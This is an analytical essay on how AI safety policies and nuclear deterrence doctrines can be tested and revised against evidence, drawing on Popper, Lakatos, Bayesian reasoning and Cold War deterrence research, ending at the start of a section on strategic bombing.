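# Whether AI safety and deterrence doctrines can be revised in light of contrary evidence

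## What is a doctrine, and what would count as evidence against it?

A doctrine is a set of beliefs about what works that an organisation adopts as its guide to action. Armed forces use the word most, and they write their doctrines into manuals and train by them, but governments and companies hold doctrines too. Since the early Cold War, the nuclear powers have acted on the belief that the threat of retaliation keeps others from attacking. The companies that build the most capable AI systems act on a newer belief, that testing will reveal a system's dangerous abilities and that safeguards will then contain them. Neither belief can be fully tested, because a government cannot invite a nuclear attack to learn whether its threats would have stopped one, and a company cannot give terrorists a dangerous system to see how much harm they do. People who hold these doctrines therefore have to rely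 on indirect evidence. How well they can judge a doctrine that way depends on exactly what it claims and what observation would contradict it.

### Theory, doctrine and policy

A theory is a claim about what causes what, and it needs no one's endorsement. A doctrine is an organisation's belief about what works, and a policy is what the organisation actually does. Harald Høiback, an officer who wrote a book on the subject, describes military doctrines as institutional beliefs about what works in war. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Nature of Military Doctrine* (2017), a doctrine still represents the institution's beliefs when a significant minority of its members disagree with it, because official endorsement makes it doctrine. Most doctrines also contain a theory. The political scientist Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, treats military doctrine as a component of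 grand strategy, which he defines as a state's theory of how to "cause" security for itself.

In the defence of the Baltic states, the theory is that an attacker who expects to lose more from a war than it gains will not attack. NATO's doctrine is that a clear promise to defend Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, backed by some forces, will lead Russia to expect such a loss. The policy consists of the treaty's mutual-defence article, the statements of presidents and ministers, the exercises and the troops. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, judged the policy healthy at the time, though it recommended clearer messages and stronger forces. A reader could accept that judgement of the policy and still doubt the theory.

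An example from AI safety can also be divided into theory, doctrine and policy. The theory is that an AI model that can replace an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people who could make a biological weapon. The doctrine is that a developer can detect this ability by testing and put safeguards in place in time. The policy is the particular tests, thresholds and restrictions that the developer uses. If thieves copied the model because the developer had guarded it badly, that would count against the policy but not the theory. The developer might also follow its policy exactly while the theory was false, because novices fail at laboratory work however good the advice. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a way to test the theory without an AI model: give some novices access to a human expert, give others none, and see at which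 steps the expert's help makes a difference.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, as opposed to misuse, in which the system does what a malicious person asks. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The early policies relied on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the developer must have a stated safeguard in place, and must if necessary delay release or further development until it does. The Carnegie Endowment reported that by September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks of this type, and sixteen companies had announced plans to write something similar.

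It is hard to establish whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Ideally, researchers would ask determined novices to produce and release one, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeeded. Since nobody can run that experiment, developers mostly test the model on quicker, easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to help novices succeed, but a good result doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

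### When does a threat deter?

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect that it will fail or cost more than it gains. In its simplest form the condition is an inequality. A challenger holds back if

p × C > q × G

where p is the probability that the defender carries out the threatened response, C is what that response would cost the challenger, q is the probability that the challenger's action succeeds, and G is what success would be worth. Suppose a government values a border province at 100 units and gives an invasion a 60% chance of success. Its expected gain is 60. If the threatened retaliation would cost it 300, it holds back as long as it puts the chance of retaliation above 20%. A defender with enormous weapons whom nobody believes therefore deters nobody. Strategists call the missing ingredient credibility, the other side's belief that the defender will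 carry out the threat.

A defender can change either side of the inequality. Deterrence by denial lowers q. If troops in the province cut the chance of a successful invasion to 20%, the expected gain falls to 20, and a 7% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. Deterrence by punishment raises the expected cost by threatening harm that may be unrelated to the province. According to *What Deters and Why*, some classic theorists thought denial was more persuasive, because a rival can see forces on the ground but has to guess at an intention to punish. Most states combine the two, which may be good strategy but makes it harder to work out afterwards which part of the posture had any effect.

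Theorists also separate general from immediate deterrence. General deterrence keeps a rival from considering a challenge, as when Soviet leaders in ordinary years gave no serious thought to a nuclear strike on the United States. Immediate deterrence stops a challenge that the rival is actively considering. This is harder because the rival by then has urgent reasons to act and may have moved its forces, which makes backing down more difficult. Historians can study the crisis in a case of immediate deterrence, but successful general deterrence leaves no such event to examine. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, lists missing data and poor insight into cause and effect among the obstacles to measuring whether deterrence works.

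(Threats can also aim to make an opponent change what it is already doing, which is coercion in the narrower sense. A state that raises the force step by step for this purpose practises coercion by graduated pressure, and the evidence for or against it is easier to see, since the opponent either changes course or does not.)

Every quantity in the inequality is the challenger's own estimate, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Japan went to war in 1941 despite strong evidence of the risks. The inequality also leaves out what the challenger expects to lose by doing nothing. *What Deters and Why* argues that Soviet leaders weighing an invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 worried mainly about a client state leaving the communist camp and played down the dangers of invading. A threat can increase the expected loss from doing nothing. If a rival interprets new deployments on its border as preparations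 to attack, waiting starts to look more dangerous than striking. Deterrence theory therefore faces a serious competing view that threats help cause the wars they are supposed to prevent.

### What would refute a doctrine?

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and he held that only falsifiable theories are scientific. Whether "credible threats prevent attack" is falsifiable depends on how analysts measure credibility. If they rate a threat beforehand, from troop numbers and treaty commitments, then an attack despite a high rating contradicts the claim. If they instead infer from the attack itself that the threat lacked credibility, no observation could contradict the claim.

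Even a claim that passes Popper's test is hard to refute, for a reason that the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later broadened. Hence its usual name, the Duhem–Quine thesis. A theory predicts nothing by itself. Newton's laws do not tell an astronomer where to look for a planet until she adds assumptions about the masses and positions of the bodies involved. The logic of a failed prediction then runs as follows:

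1. If the theory and the supporting assumptions are all true, we will observe O.
2. We do not observe O.
3. So the theory and the supporting assumptions are not all true.

A failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. When an attack comes despite a threat, the theory of deterrence may be wrong, or the attacker may have missed the signal, misjudged the forces involved, or feared something else more. Tests of AI models are ambiguous in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability might display it under different prompts, with further training or with more tools. A model may also pass a test by repeating solutions it memorised in training, without having the ability being tested.

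Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, tried to say when people should stop defending a belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, he judged whole sequences of theories, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share a "hard core", here called the core belief, that its supporters refuse to give up. When predictions fail, they instead adjust a "protective belt" of supporting assumptions. Lakatos saw nothing wrong with this in itself. For example, for nearly three centuries after Copernicus, astronomers failed to observe the small shifts in the positions of stars that a moving Earth should produce. They continued to believe that the Earth moves and blamed their instruments, and in 1838 astronomers detected the shifts with better ones.

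Lakatos calls a revision progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true. He calls it degenerating if it only explains away the failure, or if its new predictions also fail. When the orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory, astronomers posited an unseen planet, calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune. They also posited an unseen planet to explain why Mercury's orbit did not fit, but no such planet was found. Lakatos's own example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and when it came in Russia, they explained it only afterwards.

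His test carries over to deterrence quite well. Suppose a state attacks an ally that had a written guarantee but no foreign troops on its territory. A defender of the doctrine might reply that guarantees work only when foreign troops are present. This reply is progressive if she also predicts that allies with foreign troops will be attacked less often than similar allies without them, and the prediction turns out to be right. The reply that the attacker was irrational is degenerating unless she can say in advance which leaders are irrational.

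Lakatos's account is hard to apply to doctrines for two reasons. First, he set no deadline for abandoning a research programme, and a defence ministry cannot wait three centuries for better instruments. Second, a scientist can stop believing a theory without replacing it, but a government that loses faith in deterrence still has to protect its borders, so in practice it will compare its doctrine with the available alternatives.

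### How much does a quiet year teach?

That comparison is a matter of degree. Someone who believes in deterrence thinks an attack unlikely, which is weaker than thinking it impossible, so a single attack does not strictly contradict her. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to measure how far it should move her. In its odds form the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

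where the odds are those of the doctrine against a rival view, and the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the doctrine is right, divided by its probability if the rival is right. A ratio above 1 favours the doctrine, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves everything as it was.

Suppose the doctrine implies a 5% chance of an attack this year, and a rival view, perhaps that threats provoke attacks, implies 10%. An observer who starts at 50% for each view learns much more from an attack than from a peaceful year. If the year passes peacefully, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the observer's confidence in the doctrine rises to about 51%. If an attack comes, the ratio is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, and that confidence falls to 33%.

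Evidence from quiet years accumulates: ten in a row give a ratio of about 1.7, and it takes about thirteen to offset one attack. But this calculation treats each year as an independent trial, which is generous when the same two governments face each other throughout. It also assumes that attacks are more likely under the rival view. A sceptic who thinks the other side never wanted to attack would also put the yearly chance at 5% or lower. At 5% the ratio is exactly 1, so even a century of peace would not favour either view.

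A year without the event is even weaker evidence when the event is rarer. If a developer puts the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse of its model at 0.1% and a critic puts it at 1%, a year without catastrophe has a ratio of about 1.009, which barely favours the developer's estimate. A catastrophe would have a ratio of 0.1, which strongly favours the critic's, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use. Anyone who wants to learn sooner has to look for observations on which the two views disagree more sharply. Lakatos set a similar standard for new predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a prediction earns credit only if rival programmes and conventional wisdom do not also make it.

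### Three ways to respond to contrary evidence

When evidence goes against a doctrine, its holders can change the core belief, change a supporting assumption, or reinterpret the evidence. After an attack on an ally, a government might stop believing that threats prevent war and seek a settlement with the attacker. It might keep the belief, decide that its threat had not been credible, and station troops where it had relied on promises. Or it might call the attack a minor probe and claim that its threats had prevented a larger one. Similarly, a developer whose model gave dangerous help after passing every test could give up on testing as a safeguard, test more rigorously, or argue that a textbook would have supplied the same information.

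People can honestly keep a core belief in the face of contrary evidence by changing another assumption or reinterpreting the evidence. Sometimes the help really was in the textbook. A new assumption or reading is easier to trust when the people who offer it also say what they now expect to see and what would show them wrong.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which response an organisation has chosen. *What We Disagree about When We Disagree about Doctrine* draws on observation of a NATO division at work and interviews with 33 of its commanders and senior staff. It starts from the scholarly argument that deeply held beliefs about war underlie the written text and stay the same when the text changes. An army can issue a new manual, or a company a new version of its safety policy, without changing its core belief.

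## Can history show whether deterrence works?

Harry Truman claimed that he forced the Soviet Union out of Iran in 1946. Soviet troops did leave, but nobody has found a record of the nuclear threat that supposedly made them go. *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein, 1995) cites this episode and Richard Betts's wider finding that American presidents took credit for some nuclear threats that no one had made. The effects of real threats are not much easier to assess. When the other side does what a threat demanded, its leaders may have given in to the threat, acted for separate reasons, or intended to do the same thing all along. Only a record of their deliberations could show which, and governments seldom release such records.

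Failed threats leave far better evidence than successful ones, because a war produces inquiries, memoirs and eventually archives. Officials tend to credit their own policy for quiet years, as many in Israel did before Hamas attacked in October 2023.

### Counting attacks that never came

Suppose a historian lists 100 disputes in which one state might have gained something by attacking another. In 60 of them, the potential attacker never makes a move. In the other 40, it issues a challenge, such as an ultimatum or a massing of troops, and the defender answers with a threat. Ten of the challengers then back down and 30 attack. How often deterrence worked depends on what the 60 states that never made a move wanted.

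| Assumption about the 60 quiet disputes | Deterred | Potential attackers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in data on crises | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 10 of the 60 wanted to attack | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| All 60 wanted to attack | 70 | 100 | 70% |

All three rates describe the same history. A researcher can calculate only the 25% from visible events, and even then has to assume that the ten states that backed down had intended to attack. If eight of them were bluffing, the defender's threats stopped only two of the 32 states that intended to attack, or about 6%.

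A study of crises leaves out the threats that worked best, but adding every peaceful pair of states to the data would understate the effect of threats, because it would include countries that had nothing to fight about. *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal, 1989) gives an example. Suppose a study finds that an alliance with the same superpower cuts the chance of war between two states by 10%, but half of the pairs in the study never had any hostile intentions. The alliance can only have made a difference in the other half, so its true effect there is 20%.

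### Why the hardest cases end in a crisis

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) argues that crises cannot be a fair sample of all disputes, because leaders choose whether to enter them. This makes the missing cases matter more. A leader who makes a public threat and then retreats suffers politically at home, which Fearon calls an audience cost. A sensible leader therefore considers how likely the defender is to resist before challenging anyone. If resistance looks likely, opportunists stay away, and most of those who go ahead want the prize badly enough to risk a war. A further threat is unlikely to stop them, since they expected it.

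The result is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we can observe differ systematically from those we cannot. It can even reverse a finding. Suppose there are 100 disputes in which the defender has given a firm guarantee and 100 in which it has not. In each group, 20 potential challengers are determined and 80 are opportunists. Without a guarantee, all 20 determined states and 60 opportunists challenge the defender. It surprises them with a threat, the opportunists drop out, and the determined states attack. The threat has worked in 60 of 80 crises, or 75%. With a guarantee, only ten determined states and two opportunists challenge the defender. The opportunists drop out and the determined states attack, so the threat has worked in two of 12 crises, or 17%. The guarantee has halved the number of attacks, yet someone who studied only the crises would conclude that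 guarantees make deterrence fail.

Fearon finds the same pattern in two German decisions. In the dispute with Venezuela over unpaid debts, which ended in 1903, German diplomats had inquired in Washington and thought American resistance very unlikely. Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, and Germany agreed to arbitration, although historians still doubt that he would have gone to war. In July 1914, Germany backed Austria against Serbia knowing that Russia might well fight. According to his assistant's diary, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg thought the odds of that were about even. Russia's mobilisation was a much more believable signal than Roosevelt's fleet, but it failed because Germany's leaders had already accepted the risk.

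Two cases chosen to illustrate Fearon's argument do not confirm it, and the diary is a single source. But the argument also predicts, as classical deterrence theory does not, that signs of commitment visible before a crisis, such as an alliance, should be associated with deterrence failing once the crisis has begun. Fearon had tested this idea on an existing set of 58 crises in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) and reported results consistent with it. In Lakatos's terms the revision is progressive so far, because it makes a new prediction that has some support, rather than only explaining away the failures. If Fearon is right, though, researchers cannot judge how well threats prevent crises from how they perform during one.

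### What the nuclear peace proves

The best-known evidence for deterrence consists entirely of quiet years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and in the 77 years since then no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. We can work out how large the risk might have been all the same. If the chance of such a war is the same number p every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 77 peaceful years in a row is

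(1 − p)^77

The usual statistical convention is to rule out a value of p if it would have given the observed record a probability below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.038. The record is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any constant yearly risk up to about 3.8%, including one as low as one in a million. At 3.8% a year, the chance of getting through another 50 years without a nuclear war would be about 14%.

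The assumptions behind the calculation are all doubtful. The risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than in most other months. The record limits only the total risk across the whole period, so one dangerous year slightly lowers the limit for the others. If 1962 alone carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the remaining 76 years could still have averaged about 3.4% each. The years are also not independent, so 77 of them provide less evidence than 77 independent trials would. The number of nuclear-armed states has risen from two to nine, so the early decades may be a poor guide to the coming ones. Finally, a large enough nuclear war might have left nobody to make the calculation. Anyone able to make it will therefore see a record without such a war, however high the risk was, and philosophers disagree about how far to correct for that.

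Even if we knew the risk precisely, we would not know why it was low. John Mueller argues that nuclear weapons were irrelevant, because both superpowers remembered the Second World War and knew that another world war would be far worse even without nuclear weapons. Other critics argue that peace lasted despite deterrence, because each side's weapons convinced the other of its hostility. A believer in deterrence and a follower of Mueller would both have expected 77 years without a nuclear war, so the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1.

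The crises within the quiet period are more informative. Lebow and Stein studied the Cuban missile crisis using declassified documents and interviews with officials from both sides. Soviet officials told them that the American missile build-up, the deployment of missiles in Turkey and American talk of nuclear superiority had made Moscow increasingly insecure. Washington regarded these measures as defensive, but they helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba, much as his own nuclear boasts had helped persuade John F. Kennedy to speed up the build-up. Once the crisis had begun, however, fear of nuclear war pushed both men towards a compromise. On this evidence, nuclear threats helped to cause the crisis and then to end it, and a count of wars would not show either effect.

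### The rational deterrence debate

In the 1980s two pairs of political scientists tried to settle the question by counting crises, and they reached opposite answers from largely the same list. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 of what they called extended immediate deterrence, in which a challenger is considering an attack on one state and a third state threatens to defend it. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the threatened state, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no systematic difference, which makes sense given Fearon's point that alliances deter attacks mostly before a crisis begins.

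A later version of the list had 58 cases, of which Huth and Russett counted 34, or 59%, as successes. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), Huth used the list to estimate how different factors changed the odds of success. Deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny the attacker a quick victory, and when the defender answered the attacker's moves in kind. Both results fit the theory that attackers weigh losses against gains.

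In *Deterrence* (1990), Lebow and Stein re-examined 51 of the final 58 cases, having started from an earlier version of the data, and accepted only ten. In most of the cases they rejected, they found too little evidence that the challenger had seriously intended to attack, or that the defender had seriously intended to resist. A threat can't have prevented an attack that no one intended. They argued that Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911. They saw no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning to attack Turkey in 1947, and they judged that Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff.

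They counted at most two of the ten remaining cases as successes, which lowered the success rate from 59% to 20% or less. One was Egypt's attempt in 1967 to deter Israel from attacking Syria, a success so brief that they hesitated to count it. The other was the United States' warning to Turkey in 1964 not to invade Cyprus. Huth and Russett replied that the Cyprus case was the wrong type, because Washington had threatened to withhold economic aid, not to use force.

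Huth and Russett defined deterrence in nearly the same way as Lebow and Stein, but the two pairs disagreed about how to establish what a government intended. Huth and Russett relied on behaviour that others could check, such as official statements and troop movements, and wanted rules for coding cases that didn't depend on how each case turned out. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many reasons, and they relied on documents and historical context. Each pair identified a real weakness in the other's method. Troop movements alone don't show whether a government is bluffing or plans to attack, and a historian who already knows that no attack came may conclude too easily that nobody intended one.

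Fearon argues that better coding would not have ended the dispute. By counting only crises with credible threats, Lebow and Stein removed those in which opportunists had made a challenge and then backed down. The same thing happens in the invented example above, where the defender's threats succeed in 67% of all 92 crises but in only 17% of those with a firm guarantee. On this reading, the low success rate is what we would expect from rational leaders. Lebow and Stein had concluded the opposite, that leaders under intense pressure ignore or misread the threats against them.

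The success rate alone cannot show which explanation is right, since both predict frequent failure, but evidence about what leaders believed can help. Before Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973, President Anwar Sadat and his staff openly acknowledged that Israel was stronger and did not doubt that it would fight. Lebow and Stein report that Sadat attacked because he faced intense pressure at home to regain the Sinai, had lost hope in diplomacy, and expected the military balance to get worse. Israel's purchase of new aircraft convinced him to act sooner. The case supports Lebow and Stein's view that deterrence can provoke a desperate opponent. It gives little support to the view that such opponents cannot judge threats accurately, because Sadat did not misread this one.

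Much of the case against deterrence rested on studies of this type, which Achen and Snidal criticised for mostly choosing cases in which deterrence failed. Such a selection cannot show that deterrence usually fails, just as interviewing only people who caught a disease cannot show how often a vaccine works. It also cannot show what causes failure, because the same domestic pressures and misjudgements might be just as common where deterrence succeeded. Achen and Snidal called the resulting tests "so biased as to be useless" and concluded that rational deterrence theory remained the best available. They did value case studies as a source of ideas, as George and Smoke, who had written some of the best-known ones, pointed out in their reply, *Deterrence and Foreign Policy* (1989).

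Achen and Snidal are right about rates and causes, but their defence does not cover every version of the doctrine. A single good case can refute the claim that a clear, strong and believable threat always prevents attack, and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war is a strong candidate. Most theorists claim only that such threats make attack less likely, but governments often plan as if they always prevent it.

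Scholars also disagreed about which cases counted as failures. Achen and Snidal give the example of the 1958 crisis, when China shelled Quemoy, an island held by the American-backed government on Taiwan. Russett counted it as a success for deterrence, Alexander George and Richard Smoke counted it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he thought the crisis was not acute enough. Cases like this are hard to classify partly because most crises end in a bargain. For example, a defender might threaten war but then press its small ally to give up some territory, and the challenger might accept the territory and go home. Fearon says that classical theory offers no way to classify this outcome, because it includes only attack and restraint. Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001) introduced a new data set for 1895 to 1985, in which compromise is a midpoint between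 success and failure.

Later reanalyses brought no agreement either. In *Practicing Coercion*, Frank Harvey asked which conditions were necessary or sufficient for success and found that Lebow and Stein's own data supported deterrence theory better than its defenders' data did. Signorino and Tarar (2006) found that earlier studies had used flawed statistical methods, which assumed that increasing a factor such as military strength always moves the chance of success in the same direction. That direction can change in a model where each side anticipates the other's moves.

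Critics also argue that classical deterrence theory contradicts itself. Classical theorists often described nuclear confrontation as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side prefers winning to peace, peace to giving way, and giving way to a collision. Zagare points out in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that peace is unstable in this game, because either side does better by challenging an opponent who will give way. To explain why peace lasted, theorists had to assume that leaders are rational when threats deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. A theory with contradictory assumptions can yield any prediction and its opposite, so no evidence can falsify it.

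Zagare's replacement requires every player to choose rationally at every step, including steps that the game may never reach. Under this requirement, deterrence always fails unless the threat is capable, meaning that carrying it out would leave the challenger worse off than if it had left things alone. Credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a defender with an empty threat can be safe if the challenger also shrinks from a fight, and a believable threat will not prevent an attack if the challenger prefers war to the existing order. These claims are testable, which is a gain, but a correct prediction of peace is still weak evidence that threats caused it. Quackenbush, who favours Zagare's version, concedes in *Deterrence theory* (2010) that it predicts peace when the challenger simply likes things as they are, and that this is not really successful deterrence.

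### Did American retreats embolden Moscow?

Some beliefs about deterrence are specific enough to check against what an adversary said. During the Cold War, many American leaders believed that a retreat anywhere would damage American credibility everywhere. They thought that if the United States let South Vietnam fall, neighbouring countries would topple like dominoes, allies in Europe and Japan would lose faith in American promises, and the Soviet Union would push harder. This belief helped keep the United States in a war in which years of bombing failed to make North Vietnam give way. The part about Soviet thinking can be checked against the large amount of material the Soviet Union published on what its leaders and experts claimed to think.

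The political scientist Ted Hopf tested that prediction in *Peripheral Visions* (1994). He coded several hundred speeches and articles by Soviet leaders and foreign-policy specialists for the lessons they drew from conflicts in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. These lessons covered American resolve, whether other countries in the region would follow, and how America's main allies would react. Six of the conflicts were gains for Moscow: Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua. The losses were the 1966 coup in Ghana, the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, and the decline of Soviet influence in the Middle East between 1967 and 1980.

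Vietnam should have been an easy test for the domino theory to pass, since the United States had fought for years and lost. Hopf found that Soviet leaders afterwards talked mainly about the prospects for détente with the United States and Western Europe. They grew more hopeful about revolutions in poor countries, but they did not infer that Washington would abandon Europe or Japan. Leonid Brezhnev thought that American interventions in the Third World worried the allies they were meant to reassure. Hopf describes Iran and Nicaragua as another easy test that the theory failed.

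Hopf drew on the Soviet losses to suggest how deterrence theory could be repaired. He judged that Moscow did learn a deterrent lesson from the invasion of Grenada, but that force was unnecessary for the purpose and inferior to other means. The strongest support for deterrence came from the Middle East, where American diplomacy drew Egypt away from the Soviet Union. He proposed widening the theory beyond military tools to include diplomacy, economic help and the resistance of states in the region. In effect, he kept the core belief that a rival can learn caution from its setbacks, but dropped the assumption that armed force is needed to bring this about.

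Soviet leaders' public statements are an imperfect guide to what they believed, because they wrote for an audience, and a politician who hoped for détente had good reason not to boast about American weakness. A defender of the domino belief can also point out that Moscow backed the winning side in Angola within a year of the fall of Saigon, whatever its leaders were saying about Europe. Hopf's evidence counts heavily against the belief that a retreat in Asia puts Berlin at risk, but less against the more modest belief that a retreat in one poor country encourages intervention in another.

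Two later books, which relied more on records of private deliberation, supported him. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War and argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they like to its circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its rivals welcome the retreat, so they attribute it to the situation and do not expect another. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined whether leaders judge threats by an opponent's past conduct or by its present power and interests. He found that present power and interests better explained German assessments of Britain and France in the 1930s, and British and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Western leaders kept taking Khrushchev's threats seriously, for example,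 even though he repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass.

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagree with Mercer and Press. Instead of studying what leaders said during crises, they used data on militarised disputes across many countries and decades to see which states were challenged in the first place. States that had backed down in earlier disputes were roughly twice as likely to face a new challenge as states that had stood firm. Their objection to Mercer and Press is a version of Fearon's argument. Potential challengers consider a state's reputation for firmness before they act, and most of them then do nothing. By the time a crisis starts, both sides already know the reputations involved, so they discuss what is new, such as troop numbers and present stakes. A historian who reads the minutes will therefore find little mention of past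 behaviour, even if it determined which crises took place.

That is a serious objection, but the correlation may have another explanation. A state may back down because it is weak or cares little about the issue, and the same weakness or indifference may invite the next challenge. Statistical controls can remove some of this difference, but probably not all of it. Huth had also earlier linked failed deterrence to a record of intransigence as well as to a record of backing down. The findings are compatible if reputation works mainly in general deterrence and mainly among states that watch one another closely. Read this way, they would not justify fighting for a place of little value to impress a rival on another continent.

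### Does a larger nuclear arsenal win crises?

In 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies of nuclear weapons and bargaining that reached opposite conclusions. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He split the crises into pairs of opponents and counted each side of a pair as one observation, for a total of 52. The state with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 observations (54%), and the state with fewer in 4 of 26 (15%). He argued that a state with less to lose in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one.

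In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats from other states about 32%. After controlling for other differences, they found no sign that nuclear weapons made a state's threats more successful. In their view, using such weapons over a limited demand would harm the threatening state too much for the threat to be believed.

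The two studies count different events. In Kroenig's count, a state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change, so a state that uses its arsenal to defend what it has does not appear in their data as a success. Kroenig's data include no crises without nuclear weapons for comparison, while most of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data came from states that had none. It is quite possible that large arsenals help states keep what they have but not gain more, in which case both results could be correct.

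The results also depend on how each crisis is judged. The Cuban missile crisis can be counted as a victory for the United States, which had more warheads, because the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. But Kennedy also privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Lebow and Stein conclude that both sides gave way. Reclassifying one crisis would not close a gap as wide as the one Kroenig found. However, his 52 observations come from only 20 crises, and the side with more warheads was often the United States, which had many other advantages.

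Selection also affects both studies. If rivals quietly give a nuclear power what it wants, it needs to make explicit demands only of the stubborn ones, and its success rate will look poor. That would lead Sechser and Fuhrmann to underrate nuclear weapons. Selection should also have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker states in Kroenig's study, because a weaker state that enters a crisis anyway should be unusually determined, but he still found a large gap. A government could cite competent research for either a bigger or a smaller arsenal, depending on which study it chose.

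### Seven flaws, and a narrower test

In 2023, Tim Sweijs and Mattia Bertolini of HCSS collected the methodological complaints into a list of seven recurring flaws in assessments of deterrence and proposed a remedy for each. The right-hand column gives an example of each flaw, or of the difficulty behind it, from the research described above.

| Flaw | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not defining the behaviour to be deterred | Name the specific acts | Whether a forced concession counts as a failure |
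| Indicators that do not measure what they should | Use several, and direct ones where possible | Troop movements as proof of intent to attack |
| Misjudging who is defending and who is challenging | Treat both sides as threatening each other | Missiles in Turkey and Cuba |
| One standard for a strategy with several parts | Judge each part separately | Crisis results used to judge general deterrence |
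| The dog that didn't bark: assuming that a threat explains the absence of attack | Show motive, means and opportunity, and argue what would have happened otherwise | The 60 quiet disputes |
| Ignoring the limits of a method | Combine statistics with case studies | Studies that look only at failures |
| Ignoring how leaders actually decide | Study the decision from the inside | Sadat's reasoning in 1973 |

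Most of these remedies are a matter of discipline, and any defence ministry could adopt them. The fifth is harder. To show that a threat prevented an attack, an analyst must establish that the other side had the motive, the means and the opportunity, and that it would probably have attacked if the threat had been absent. Means and opportunity are often visible from outside. Motive usually isn't, and the documents that might reveal it tend to appear decades later, after the ministry has bought the weapons and retired the people who chose them. (War games offer quicker answers, because the organisers can vary the threat and watch the reaction, but the players risk nothing.)

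Combining statistics with case studies will not remove the selection effect either if both draw on the same crises. Fearon suggests treating general and immediate deterrence as two decisions in one sequence and forming separate expectations about each.

Crisis data can show whether violence at one move in a crisis makes violence at the next more likely. A more recent paper, *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), written for a project supporting US Strategic Command, examined this in all 300 international crises between 1963 and 2019. It divided the opening of each crisis into three moves: the challenger's first act, the defender's response, and the challenger's reply. It also examined how far the link between violence at one move and the next depended on visible traits of the two states, such as their military spending,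 allies and political stability.

A state that shows restraint early in a crisis makes its promises more believable but may look weak. Using force makes its threats more believable, but may provoke the opponent or suggest that the state will exploit any concession. Beardsley and colleagues found that crises were most likely to stay peaceful when states avoided violence themselves and had obvious strength in reserve. It also helped if the opponent's public and allies wanted to avoid escalation. When the stakes were low, states tended to answer force with force and restraint with restraint, so an early blow meant to make the other side back down was unlikely to work. These results could help a government that already faces a challenge. But as the researchers point out, general deterrence had failed before any of the 300 crises began, so their data cannot show how many other challenges it prevented.

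## How did strategic bombing doctrine survive its failed predictions?

Bombing leaves far more evidence than deterrence does. An air force knows how many aircraft it sent and how many came back, and if its side wins, it can read the enemy's production records. Strategic bombing means attacking a country's industry, transport and civilian morale, rather than its armed forces, to destroy its ability or will to fight. American airmen built a doctrine around it between the world wars, and then had three good chances to learn whether the doctrine was right: the air battles over Germany in 1943, a government study of the whole campaign in 1945, and the bombing of North Vietnam, which war games and intelligence estimates had examined in advance.

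### Three predictions

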